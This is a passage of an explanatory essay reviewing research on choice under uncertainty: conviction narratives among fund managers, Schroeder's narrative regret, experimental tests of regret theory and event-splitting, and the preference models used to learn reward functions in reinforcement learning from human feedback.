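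A blender takes years to pay off, and there will be bad news along the way. If the first shipment sells poorly, the toaster maker may carry on while staying curious about what went wrong and ready to change course. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, call this an integrated state. In a divided state, she would stop noticing whatever didn't fit her story. Tuckett and Nikolic cite analyses of large collections of text which found that, before the 2008 financial crisis, the themes became less varied and words expressing anxiety became rarer relative to words expressing excitement. But one crisis provides very little evidence that these changes are a reliable warning sign.

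### The fund managers

Chong and Tuckett introduced the term "conviction narrative" in *Constructing Conviction through Action and Narrative* (2015) to describe how fund managers cope with uncertainty about the shares they buy. The evidence came largely from interviews with 52 managers in 2007 and 2011. The group included quantitative managers as well as traditional stock-pickers (Tuckett and Taffler, *Fund Management*, 2012).

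The managers described particular decisions to buy or sell, and independent coders sorted the reasons given in 165 accounts of buying from 2007. In 45 per cent, the reason given was that the manager had spotted something attractive through exceptional ability or effort, and in 39 per cent it was that the company or sector offered an exceptional opportunity. About 90 per cent of the managers told at least one story that made an investment exciting, and 88 per cent told at least one that raised a worry and then relieved it.

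A manager whom Tuckett and Nikolic call Tristan Cooper was considering investing in a construction company worth about €2 billion. Its shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities that cost about €60 million, or 3 per cent of the company's value. Cooper had a rule of thumb that shares depressed by a passing scandal recover. He visited the finance director, found the explanation convincing and bought. Six months later the company disclosed a second irregularity, of about €50 million. By his own arithmetic this hardly mattered, but his story had depended on the finance director being in control. He held on for a while, saw people he knew selling, and sold when the shares were down about 14 per cent. The shares later recovered all their losses.

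Tuckett and Nikolic suggest that feelings of conviction give people an advantage over a computer that only generates scenarios. Cooper's case is weak support for this, because a program that also had a rule for choosing would have bought the shares and held them without any conviction. Conviction helps people overcome hesitation, a problem that machines need not have.

In the interviews, managers explain their decisions with stories, as one would expect when people are asked to account for a decision. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews can't settle how the managers thought at the time. The psychologist Nick Chater suspects that people make up such stories afterwards to justify themselves. In their published response, Johnson and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that stories also cause decisions, because changing one part of a story in an experiment changes what people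 then choose.

### Experiments on forecasts

In one experiment, participants read about invented companies and predicted their share prices. Some companies had announced good news, such as higher earnings, and some bad news, such as fewer oil discoveries. All the announcements came before the latest share price, so according to standard financial theory the price already reflected them. Participants still predicted that prices would rise 10.1 per cent over the next two weeks after good news and fall 5.9 per cent after bad news. When there was no news, they predicted a rise of 4.3 per cent.

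Real prices keep moving a little in the direction of the news before drifting back, and participants might have known that. If so, they should have predicted a smaller gap between good and bad news after a year. Instead, the gap they predicted grew from 16 percentage points to 22. Johnson and colleagues conclude that participants had sorted the companies into good ones and bad ones and predicted their futures accordingly. That seems right, but someone who doesn't know that prices absorb news could make the same forecasts using probabilities.

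Another experiment varied the reason given for a past price change. Participants were more inclined to expect a trend to continue when they had an explanation than when they had none, and most inclined when the cause was inside the company, such as a bad management decision. Even when the researchers said the change was random, participants made more optimistic predictions after a rise than after a fall.

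In the most telling experiment, Johnson and colleagues told participants that one government policy was likelier than another, and in one version gave the probabilities as 75 and 25 per cent. They then varied each policy's effect on prices. Participants' forecasts changed a great deal when the likelier policy's effect changed, but not at all when the less likely policy's did. The researchers call this digitization.

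Suppose the more likely of two policies, with a probability of 75 per cent, would lower prices by 8 per cent and the other would raise them by 4 per cent. The weighted average is 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5 per cent. If the less likely policy would instead raise prices by 20 per cent, the average becomes −1 per cent. Someone who treats 75 per cent as certainty forecasts −8 per cent in both cases. This contradicts expected utility theory and prospect theory, both of which give some weight to a 25 per cent chance.

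However, these participants were not facing radical uncertainty, since some had the probabilities in front of them. The experiment shows that people drop a less likely story even when they could easily weigh it, not that they turn to stories because probabilities are missing. People do take a second possibility into account when it involves danger or wrongdoing, and experts in a field may do so more generally.

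### Whether stories escape the problem that defeats probability

Savage distinguished small-world decisions, which have a short list of options and outcomes, from the grand-world decision, in which a person considers everything. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) accuses Johnson and colleagues of a double standard, because they fault probability for failing at grand-world decisions but apply their own theory only after something has narrowed the possible stories to a few. The toaster maker compared two stories but could have thought of thousands. If rules of thumb can narrow the stories for her, they can also narrow a Bayesian's hypotheses to three, which makes the calculations manageable. Greco also points out that Bayesian models of vision have been fruitful even though they face the same worry about arbitrary starting probabilities.

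Johnson and colleagues reply that they don't claim to explain in detail how people come up with stories. They say culture supplies many of them ready-made, and memory supplies causes and analogies for the rest. They agree that probability theorists may in principle use rules of thumb too, but say that in practice those theorists treat the rules as approximations to an optimal answer, which doesn't exist under radical uncertainty. They also say people can judge one thing more likely than another without numbers, as when someone sees at a glance which of two bags holds more black marbles.

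This concedes most of what Greco asked for, because a culture that supplies stories can also supply hypotheses. The marbles example supports Johnson and colleagues less than it seems to. Savage showed that numerical probabilities can be derived from comparisons of this sort if a person's judgements of what is likelier are complete and consistent enough. Johnson and colleagues therefore have to argue that people's comparisons are too incomplete or inconsistent for that. The digitization result is better support for their position, and Greco exempts it from the criticism.

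Ford and Kay pointed out that Savage's theory makes no claim about how people think, so a person could think in stories and still choose as if maximising expected utility. Johnson and colleagues reply that economists have often treated the theory as a description of how people think. They could have added that someone who ignores a 25 per cent chance doesn't choose as if maximising expected utility.

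### One future or several

Breithaupt, Hicks and colleagues (2023), in *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility*, think that people keep several possibilities open throughout a decision rather than settling on a single story, and that this flexibility is useful. Johnson and colleagues respond that people can consider many futures, but one at a time, and then adopt one provisionally. They say people usually can't hold several at once and weigh each by its probability. In a later digitization study, participants again ignored the less likely possibility in their forecasts, but they were less confident when it implied a different future. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this doubt can lead people to hedge.

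The disagreement returns when people hedge. If the toaster maker expects the blender to succeed but rents a factory for six months instead of ten years, the story she rejected has influenced what she did. Her choice of six months rather than two years then needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that she gave failure some weight, which is very close to giving it a probability.

Caldwell (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory gains from a richer formal model*, finds the theory convincing as a description but wants a version that predicts choices. One proposal is to give every element of a story a single number for how good or bad it feels. Johnson and colleagues object that this number would effectively be a utility, whereas feelings have several dimensions. Friston (2023), in *Really radical?*, asks whether a Bayesian model could incorporate the theory and reproduce people's decisions.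 Johnson and colleagues think such models suit vision and movement, where the environment changes slowly, but doubt that they suit an economy, where the process that generates events can change.

King asked whether a general theory of choice under radical uncertainty is possible. Johnson and colleagues answer that it probably isn't, if the theory has to take in a manageable set of facts and produce a choice. They aim to explain decisions, not predict them, so their theory fits the toaster maker equally well whether or not she launches the blender. Researchers can test parts of the theory, such as the claim that people forecast from one story at a time, but they can't yet use it to predict what she will do.

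### Regret and the story of one's life

In Conviction Narrative Theory, people use stories to choose, and regret is one of many feelings that an imagined future can arouse. The philosopher Mark Schroeder accepts that regret is a real pain that any rational choice should take into account. He thinks that people also care about the story for its own sake, and that this explains why anticipated regret can settle a major life decision. In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, Schroeder (2018) describes Dwight, who has spent eight years building a small company whose product competes with those of much larger firms. The largest rival offers him a lot of money and double pay for his whole team, but it will shelve the product. The work would be much the same, and Dwight suspects he would be happier without the strain of running a company. He is torn until he asks himself what he might regret.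 He could deeply regret selling if it turned out badly, but he can't see himself regretting having stayed. He turns the offer down, with his team's agreement.

Suppose we score Dwight's later satisfaction out of 10, using invented figures.

| | Chance of going well | Score if well | Score if badly | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.7 | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Keep the company | 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

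Expected utility favours selling. So does regret theory, which attaches the larger possible regret to keeping the company. If Dwight keeps it and it goes badly, he may have missed a payoff of 9, while if he sells and that goes badly, he can have missed only one of 8. The regret he dreads therefore depends on what he will be unable to stop thinking about, not on the gap between payoffs.

Schroeder also rejects the idea that regret is simply advice from a wiser future self. In one example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as the water rises, and you don't know which. Blocking their shaft saves all ten, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. You should block neither, even though you know that once you learn where the miners were, you will think you should have blocked that shaft. That later judgment will rely on information you don't have when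 you decide.

He objects that regret theory requires people to care absurdly much about regret. Suppose you can choose between $1 million for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $10 million, and the extra $9 million is worth as much to you as the first million. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 1 for the sure sum. You would face regret only one time in ten, so it would have to be more than eight times as bad as the first million is good for you to take the sure sum. That does sound absurd, but other cases require much less regret. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox, if each dollar is worth the same, the regret of getting nothing after turning down $2,400 need only be as bad as losing a little over $900.

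Schroeder's own explanation starts from major life choices, which you know in advance you will always have to include when you tell yourself how you came to be who you are. Dwight's sale is such a choice, unlike which soap he buys. *Narrative regret* is the feeling of being unable to accept yourself as the author of that story. It is worse than an ordinary unpleasant feeling because it may make it hard to go on with your plans. When Dwight imagines regret, he is finding out which life he could accept having chosen. That would explain why the thought settles the question for him instead of being just one more drawback to weigh.

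### What an outcome score would miss

Both bad results in Dwight's table score 3, because his pay, hours and boredom are the same in each. If Schroeder is right, they are still not equally bad, because in one Dwight stood by what he had built and failed, and in the other he gave it up for nothing. A score for the outcome omits how he got there and whether he can accept the choice he made.

Another of Schroeder's characters, Crystal, risks a worse outcome for the sake of her story. She is a doctor applying for further training, and a computer assigns places using the rankings that candidates and hospitals submit. The method guarantees that she can't lose a place she wants by ranking honestly. She prefers two smaller programmes to the famous University Medical Center, where she has misgivings about the director, but she ranks the famous one first and hopes it turns her down. If it does, she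 gets the same place as with an honest ranking, but if it accepts her, she may lose a place she preferred. Judged by where she trains, her ranking is never better than an honest one and sometimes worse, so it is a dominated action. All she can gain is the knowledge that she couldn't have gone to the famous hospital, which would let her drop it from her story.

A designer could fix part of this by scoring whole histories, which would distinguish "sold, then unhappy" from "stayed, then unhappy", and Crystal's history with the rejection from her history without it. In Dwight's case, keeping the company would be the better choice only if selling and being unhappy scored below about −2.7. Scoring one step at a time is harder, because later events change what earlier ones mean. A classmate from school may not matter to your story until you meet again decades later and marry, and nobody would have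 known at the time to record details such as where you sat.

People can tell different stories about the same life, even when every event in it is known. Someone who retells failures as lessons may accept a life they otherwise couldn't bear. Whoever defines the score has to decide whether to use the story Dwight hopes for now or the one he will have settled on in twenty years.

### Children, sunk costs and retold stories

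Anyone deciding whether to have children has to make that choice. Schroeder notes the common belief that parents seldom regret having had their children, while some childless people regret having none. On that basis, someone who chose to avoid regret should keep having children without end. Schroeder replies that parents avoid regret because they come to love the child and tell a story in which the decision made sense. You may not want to tell that story now. If you dislike children and have them only to avoid regret, the story of your life becomes one in which fear of regret mattered most.

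This is a good reply, but it also weakens the evidence from Dwight's regret. After a disappointing sale, he might come to tell a story about a tired founder who got out in time. Schroeder says that the regret we anticipate is usually what we would feel if we did not later adopt a story we now hope not to tell. In that case Dwight's present hopes guide his decision, and imagining regret only helps him discover them. Asking people years later how much they regret a decision would not reveal the hopes they had when they made it.

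Economists would call Dwight's eight years a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect his choice because he can't get them back. Schroeder's account gives him a reason to count them, since they determine what selling would mean in the story of his life. Schroeder's four cases are invented, and he claims only that such reasoning is intelligible, not that everyone should follow it. But a gambler who keeps playing because he can't bear to have lost so much for nothing could give the same reason as Dwight, and Schroeder offers no way to tell the two apart.

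## The evidence on whether people choose by regret

Schroeder's invented characters can't show how often people choose by regret. Popular accounts often assume the answer. For example, Nautilus' *The Power of Regret* (2024) lists avoiding regret among the main motivators of human behaviour, though it adds that Kahneman and Tversky started from that idea and found behaviour it could not explain.

Researchers have tested whether people choose by regret in two main ways. Some experiments keep each gamble's payoffs and probabilities fixed and change only which payoffs occur together. This should affect the choices only of people who compare the options state by state, which economists call correlation sensitivity. Other experiments change what people will find out about the option they reject. Regret theory has done badly in the first kind of experiment, while regret as a motive has done somewhat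 better in the second.

### Early support and the event-splitting effect

In two papers from 1988, Loomes reported experiments of the first kind in which participants chose differently when the same payoffs were paired differently, as regret theory predicts.

In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden showed that much of this support could have come from the way experimenters displayed the gambles. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, reproduces one of their problems, in which ticket A gives a 45 per cent chance of £11 and ticket B a 55 per cent chance of £7. The tickets can match up like this:

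| | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|
| A | £11 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £7 |

or like this:

| | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £11 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £7 | £7 | £0 |

Regret theory predicts that more people will choose A in the first display than in the second, because turning it down could mean missing out on £11 in the first but only £4 in the second. But the second display also has an extra column, so A's £0 and B's £7 each appear twice. If people give a payoff more weight because they see it twice, A will look worse and B better, even to someone who never compares the two tickets. This event-splitting effect therefore predicts the same shift as regret theory here.

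A fair test shows the first matching in three columns as well:

| | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £11 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £7 | £7 |

Every payoff now fills the same number of columns under both matchings. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for event-splitting in this way, the effect of the matching shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They still saw a tendency in the direction regret theory predicts, and thought it might be clearer in other problems.

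Their caution was reasonable, because this test can miss people who fit the theory perfectly. With the earlier Q(d) = d^1.5, A scores higher by 0.45 × 36.5 − 0.55 × 18.5 = 6.2 under the first matching and by 0.45 × 8 − 0.10 × 18.5 = 1.7 under the second. Someone with this Q chooses A both times, so their choices would show no sensitivity to regret in the experiment.

### Measuring each person's aversion to large regrets

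Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to measure Q directly, using their series of adjusted bets. They tested 55 students in Barcelona and excluded one who misunderstood the task. Each bet had exactly two events with different payoffs, which ruled out event-splitting. The average Q was convex, as regret theory requires. It was close to d^1.89 in one measurement and d^1.73 in a second with different stakes. With a power of 1.89, doubling a gap makes it count 3.7 times as much.

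Each bet depended on earlier answers, so a participant could get better bets later by overstating the early ones. Loewenfeld argues that this could make Q look convex when it isn't. Bleichrodt and colleagues had checked for overstating by repeating the opening questions, and the answers were not significantly higher the second time.

The problem with how they selected participants is harder to dismiss. Prospect theory could explain most of the same answers, so they included a question for which it and regret theory predict different answers. They then dropped seven people whose answers were too far from regret theory's prediction. The remaining participants fitted the prediction on average, which is unsurprising after that selection, and the evidence was more ambiguous with everyone included. The researchers report that a stricter or looser cut-off would not have changed their conclusions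 about Q. But according to Loewenfeld, Andersson and colleagues did not find the same result when they repeated the measurement with online workers in 2023.

A good measurement of Q should also predict a person's other choices. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured Q for 54 students in Rotterdam and then gave each of them 14 sets of three bets, designed around that student's own answers to produce a preference cycle. For a student with average answers, six amounts equally spaced in choiceless utility were about €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. One set of bets then looked like this, with each column equally likely:

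| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €76 | €76 | €46 |
| B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| C | €61 | €61 | €76 |

A is two steps better than B in column 1 and one step worse in each of the other columns, so someone averse to large regrets chooses A over B. For the same reason, they choose B over C and C over A.

Baillon and colleagues excluded four students who seemed confused. Of the other 50, 35 had a convex Q, so regret theory predicted that most would choose in this circle. Only 6 per cent did, and 4 per cent chose in the opposite circle. Across the 14 sets, the share who cycled in either direction ranged from 6 to 20 per cent. Simulated participants who followed regret theory but made mistakes cycled more than 25 per cent of the time in every version of the simulation, and about half the time in the more realistic ones. Prospect theory predicted the students' choices better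 than regret theory did. A convex Q measured this way therefore seems to predict the same people's later choices poorly.

Even the few cycles that appear may be mistakes. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, offered 127 students a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 90 per cent chance of $50 and a sure $37, two at a time. The students completed two rounds, each containing two sets of the three choices. In the first round, seven students made the cycle that regret theory predicts in one set and four made it in the other, but only one made it in both sets. This shows how easily an experimenter could mistake a slip for a preference. The experiment is still a weak test of regret theory, because Birnbaum and Schmidt designed it for two other theories that predict the opposite cycle, and they didn't show participants which payoffs would occur together.

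### Separating the matching from the display

Event-splitting was also a problem in tests of salience theory, which is closely related to regret theory. Bordalo and colleagues made the Allais paradox disappear by using a single draw to settle both options instead of a separate draw for each. But separate draws require four columns of payoffs instead of three. The extra column repeats the riskier option's top prize, alongside the other option's lowest payoff, so event-splitting alone would make the riskier option look better.

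Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the two explanations with 296 students at Renmin University in Beijing. For 149 of them, the number of columns changed with the matching, as in the earlier experiments. The other 147 always saw five columns. The table takes the share of students who showed the Allais pattern, minus the share who showed its reverse, and gives the change in this difference when separate draws replaced a single draw.

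| Main payoffs | Columns changed too | Columns stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 120 and 0 | +46 points | +11 points |
| 95, 76 and 5 | +24 points | −1 point |
| 145, 104 and 22 | +28 points | −14 points |
| Average | +33 points | −1 point |

On average, the display accounted for the whole effect. With the columns fixed, the results for one problem modestly favoured regret theory and salience theory, and those for another went slightly more strongly against them.

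The same students also chose between pairs of bets that had the same average payoff and the same spread, but in each pair one bet had a small chance of an especially good payoff. In the more symmetric pairs, with the columns fixed, 53 per cent chose that bet under one matching and 51 per cent under the other. Two other teams ran their own versions of this test. None of the three teams found the effect that salience theory predicts once they had controlled for event-splitting, though they disagreed about what happens when the display changes too.

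### Two tickets with the same payoffs

In a second project, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, used tickets with identical payoffs and probabilities, like the four spinner tickets that run in a circle. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, and Loewenfeld's thesis contains an earlier version with the detailed figures. A typical choice looked like this, with all three results equally likely:

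| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Ticket B | 0 | 101 | 53 |

Ticket A pays 101 more than B in one case, while B pays 48 more than A in another and 53 more in a third. A person who is averse to large regrets chooses A. Anyone who looks only at each ticket's own payoffs is indifferent, so a group of such people should choose A about half the time. Because the tickets are otherwise equivalent, even a slight aversion to large regrets would lead someone to choose A, so this test should detect people whom Starmer and Sugden's test could miss. Event-splitting can't affect the result, because each payoff appears once on both tickets.

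The results went against regret theory in every experiment. After Loewenfeld and Zheng excluded people who failed an attention check, the groups who saw this standard display chose as follows.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the ticket regret theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Beijing students | 289 | 48.1% |
| First online experiment | 145 | 45.1% |
| Second online experiment | 158 | 39.0% |

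The laboratory figure is close enough to 50 per cent to be due to chance. Online, people favoured the ticket that wins more often by more than chance would explain. Even the largest gap, 11 points, is a small effect by the usual conventions.

The preference could still cost people money. In some choices, Loewenfeld and Zheng added a little to every payoff of one ticket, which made it plainly better. In the second online experiment, participants with the standard display chose the worse ticket 15 per cent of the time when the better one won more often, and 27 per cent of the time when it won less often. Loewenfeld saw a similar pattern among 144 students in Toulouse who chose between tickets with six possible results. There, 87 per cent took the better ticket when it usually won, and 59 per cent took it when it usually lost.

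Participants varied widely around these averages. Loewenfeld and Zheng used a statistical method to sort all 467 people in the second online experiment into four groups by their pattern of choices. About 49 per cent showed no sensitivity to the matching. Another 17 per cent strongly favoured the ticket that won more often, 21 per cent weakly favoured it, and 13 per cent seemed to choose at random. No group chose as regret theory predicts. When Loewenfeld and Zheng allowed for seven groups, one did choose that way, but it contained only 1.4 per cent of the participants.

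The other participants in that experiment helped to show why people compare payoffs. For 159 of them, payoffs in the same column did not occur together, and the two tickets in fact always paid the same. They chose the ticket with the one big win 46.1 per cent of the time, so the layout alone had some influence. Another 150 saw columns that gave no reason to compare different payoffs, and had to work out for themselves which payoffs occurred together. They chose that ticket 43.3 per cent of the time. Some people therefore seem to compare payoffs deliberately, as regret theorists suppose, but draw the opposite conclusion to the one regret theory predicts.

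### Fearing frequent regrets more than large ones

People who choose the ticket that usually wins may still care about regret. Ticket B turns out worse than ticket A one time in three and better two times in three, so someone who wanted to regret the choice as seldom as possible would take B. In the formula, that person's Q would be concave instead of convex. If Q(d) is the square root of d, A's single advantage counts for 10.0 and B's two advantages count for 6.9 + 7.3 = 14.2.

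*Regret in Experience-Based Decisions* gives this reading some support. In the experiment, 52 people chose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier option and saw both payoffs each time. The riskier option did better on 80 per cent of draws. Participants strongly preferred it when the two options had the same average payoff, although its losses to the safer option were larger on average than its wins.

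But a regret theory with a concave Q loses most of what attracted economists to the original. If Q is the square root, the sum for the first choice in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox is 0.33 − 0.01 × 4.9 = 0.28, so the theory predicts that a person will take the gamble that most people refuse. Loewenfeld adds that a concave Q predicts an aversion to long shots, whereas many people like them. So even if some people try to avoid frequent regrets, that can't explain the paradoxes that led to the theory.

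### Choosing when you will learn what you missed

These experiments all changed the payoffs or how they matched up. Zeelenberg and his colleagues changed what people would find out. In experiments published in 1996, participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, knowing they would learn the result of the one they chose. Some also knew they would learn the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose. These participants were more likely to choose the riskier gamble, which spared them from turning it down and then seeing it win. When participants were sure to learn the safer gamble's result instead, more of them chose the safer one. Curiosity would have had the opposite effect, because participants could see both results only by choosing the gamble whose result they would not otherwise learn.

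Loewenfeld and Zheng found no effect of feedback in their experiments. In the laboratory, 47.8 per cent of ticket choices matched regret theory's prediction when participants saw the result at once, and 48.4 per cent did when they had to wait. But this hardly contradicts Zeelenberg's result, because only the timing of the feedback changed, and no choice let participants avoid finding out what they had missed.

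Lisa Posey, Anthony Kwasnica and Charles Geier tested for regret and loss aversion together in *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision* (2026). According to Wagner's *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy* (2026), they gave 228 people $17 each and asked them to choose repeatedly between two gambles. Each gamble had a 75 per cent chance of its higher payoff. In the first, people always won or lost $7. The second started out worse than the first and improved from round to round.

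In one version, participants learned only the result of the gamble they chose. Those who took the second gamble would never know what the first would have paid, whereas anyone who lost $7 on the first would know the second would have turned out better. People who dread regret therefore had a reason to take the second gamble, and that reason was weaker in the version where everyone saw both results. Women were 6 percentage points more likely to take the second gamble when they would learn only their own result, while men's choices didn't change.

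The possibility of losing money had a larger effect, making participants 10 points more likely to avoid the second gamble (15 points for women and 8 for men). Regret had a measurable influence, but it was smaller than that of loss aversion and appeared in only about half the population. The difference between the sexes comes from one experiment and needs to be replicated before anybody relies on it.

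### Lotteries, doctors and vaccines

A Dutch lottery provides a similar test outside the laboratory. In the Postcode Lottery the winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can find out that they would have won. In the state lottery, people who don't play never find out. Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters reported in 2004 that people who expected to regret not playing were more likely to intend to play the Postcode Lottery, but that expected regret did not predict intentions for the state lottery. This difference fits anticipated regret well, although the data are survey answers.

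Some researchers infer regret from choices that don't involve feedback. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Regret in Decision-Making*, William Ryan and Stephen Baum describe experiments in which people paid more to raise a chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent than from 20 to 30 per cent. They argue that people imagine losing and ask whether they could have prevented it. Raising the chance from 20 to 30 per cent would prevent 10 of every 80 losses, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent would prevent 10 of every 20, so a person who declined the second improvement and lost would have much more reason to blame themselves.

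Ryan and Baum also asked people to choose between raising one patient's chance of survival from 20 to 30 per cent and raising another's from 80 to 85 per cent. About half the doctors chose the second patient, although choosing the first saves twice as many lives on average. Medical professionals were almost twice as likely as laypeople to choose the second patient. People chose the first patient more often when they imagined facing the same decision many times.

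Ryan and Baum say that the amounts people paid closely follow their regret formula. But prospect theory predicts something similar without assuming that people imagine blaming themselves. With its usual decision weights, raising the chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent is worth about 1.8 times as much as raising it from 20 to 30 per cent. The experiments would be better evidence for regret if people cared less about the likely win when they knew they would never find out whether the improvement would have mattered.

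Health researchers more often ask people directly how much they would regret not having a vaccine or a screening test. Charalambous (2025), in *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, cites studies that link anticipated regret to higher vaccination rates, but builds the effect into a simulated epidemic, so the simulation can't test it. The link in those studies is hard to interpret, because someone who has already decided to get vaccinated will expect to regret not doing so. Trials that prompt people to think about regret are more informative. Ronan O'Carroll and colleagues ran one in Scotland with about 60,000 people due for bowel-cancer screening, and found that adding questions about anticipated regret to a questionnaire did not raise the number who took the test.

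### Patients who seem not to feel regret

Researchers have also studied people with brain damage to test whether regret causes people's choices. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues compared healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Participants chose between two gambles and then saw either the result of their own gamble or the results of both. Healthy participants felt worse about a result when the other gamble had paid more, and with experience they began to choose in ways that avoided this feeling. The patients reported no such regret and did not learn to choose in this way.

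Five patients is a very small sample, and a later experiment complicated the result. Sara Levens and colleagues (2014) found that patients with damage to the outer part of the region reported feelings that depended less on the missed result, while patients with damage nearer the middle of the brain made worse choices. If different injuries affect the feeling and the choices, Camille's patients may have chosen badly for some reason other than a lack of regret. The experiments remain good evidence that healthy people feel regret when they see what they missed, but weaker evidence that they need regret to choose well.

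### Growth as an alternative to regret

People can also depart from standard expected utility for reasons that don't involve comparing options. Suppose somebody has £100 and can take a bet on a coin toss, gaining £50 on heads and losing £40 on tails. One head and one tail leave them with £110, so repeating the bet tends to make them richer. Now suppose heads raises their wealth by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. The first toss is the same as before, with an average result of £105. But one head and one tail now leave them with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90, and somebody who keeps betting will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

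A person who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible over time should therefore accept the first bet and refuse the second. In the first case they should choose as if each pound were worth the same, and in the second as if utility were the logarithm of wealth. This idea comes from ergodicity economics, which studies when the average over many possible outcomes differs from what one person experiences over time.

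*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Peters, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made risky choices under both kinds of dynamics, with real consequences and a running total of their wealth. The researchers estimated each person's utility function separately for the two conditions. The functions changed with the dynamics, and the changes strongly supported the researchers' preregistered quantitative predictions.

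Participants' changing attitudes to risk are a problem for the usual assumption that each person has one stable utility function, but not for outcome-maximising objectives in general. Participants still behaved as if they were maximising an average, and the value of a gamble didn't depend on what the rejected one would have paid. Someone who saw only the changing attitudes might have blamed emotion, but the participants were adjusting sensibly to a different environment.

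The growth account doesn't rule out regret, though. It doesn't explain why people choose differently when they will learn the result of a gamble they rejected, as they did in Zeelenberg's experiments. It also applies less well to bets that a person takes only once, because there is no long run to plan for.

### Which forms of regret survive

Regret theory's distinctive assumption is that people are disproportionately averse to large regrets. This now has little support as a general account of choice. The best evidence for it is a measurement that failed to predict people's later choices, and the most sensitive test found almost nobody who fits it. There is better evidence that some people dislike frequent regrets, but they are a minority.

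The evidence still supports a more limited role for anticipated regret. Some people will change a choice to avoid finding out that they could have done better, at least when the options are otherwise close. The 1982 formula includes payoffs and probabilities but not what the person will later learn. David Bell added this the following year, proposing that people feel less regret if they never discover the result they missed. His version doesn't need to assume that large regrets count disproportionately, and it fits the feedback experiments better than the original.

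## Whether people who train machines judge results or decisions

People who choose gambles for themselves show little aversion to large regrets. People who train machines instead judge behaviour that has already happened. Engineers depend on these judgements when nobody can write a suitable reward by hand, such as a reward for answering questions helpfully. The machine learns to decide well if the judges reward good decisions, but if they reward good results, it may learn to prefer whichever option usually turns out to look better.

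### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. Engineers then look for a reward function that makes those picks likely, and train the machine to maximise it. Even if some reward function can express what the people want, engineers still have to infer it from the picks.

For that they need an assumption about how people pick. The usual one is that people compare partial return, the total reward collected within each stretch. If the totals are G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person picks the first stretch is

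P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

If two stretches have equal totals, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A stretch that leads by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95 per cent chance, so under the formula people make more mistakes when the totals are close. The engineers don't know the rewards at first, so they adjust them until the formula gives high probabilities to the picks people made.

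Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that partial return ignores where a stretch starts and where it leads. They proposed that people compare decision regret instead. Two definitions are needed to calculate it. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if every later action is the best one. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is called the advantage, although it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. The decision regret of a stretch adds up the shortfalls:

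regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)] = −Σ A(s, a)

The probability of picking the first stretch then has the same form as before, with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of G₁ − G₂.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door five steps away and loses 1 point for each step. In one stretch it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. When nothing is random, the regret of a stretch is the value at the start minus the sum of the reward collected and the value at the end.

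| | Reward collected | Value at start | Value at end | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the door | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Partial return predicts that people will be evenly split. Decision regret predicts that 98 per cent will pick the stretch that approaches the door, which is surely closer to the truth. Knox and colleagues give a similar example with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall, and the other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far, so partial return predicts that people will prefer it.

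### A good bet that loses

Decision regret and felt regret can differ when chance is involved. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a machine can choose between a certain 0 and a bet with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision even when it loses.

| | Reward collected | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet and wins | 11 | 0 |
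| Takes the bet and loses | −10 | 0 |
| Plays safe | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who judges by decision regret rates the machine that won the bet and the machine that lost it equally, and ranks both above the machine that played safe. But a person who had lost 10 on the bet would probably feel regret, because playing safe would have lost nothing. External regret also depends on what actually happened, so it counts the loss. Evidence that people feel regret therefore doesn't support the claim that they judge machines by decision regret, and in this case it counts against it.

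### What endless comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which standard engineers should *want* people to use. They asked whether unlimited comparisons, covering every possible pair of stretches, would be enough to work out which policies are best.

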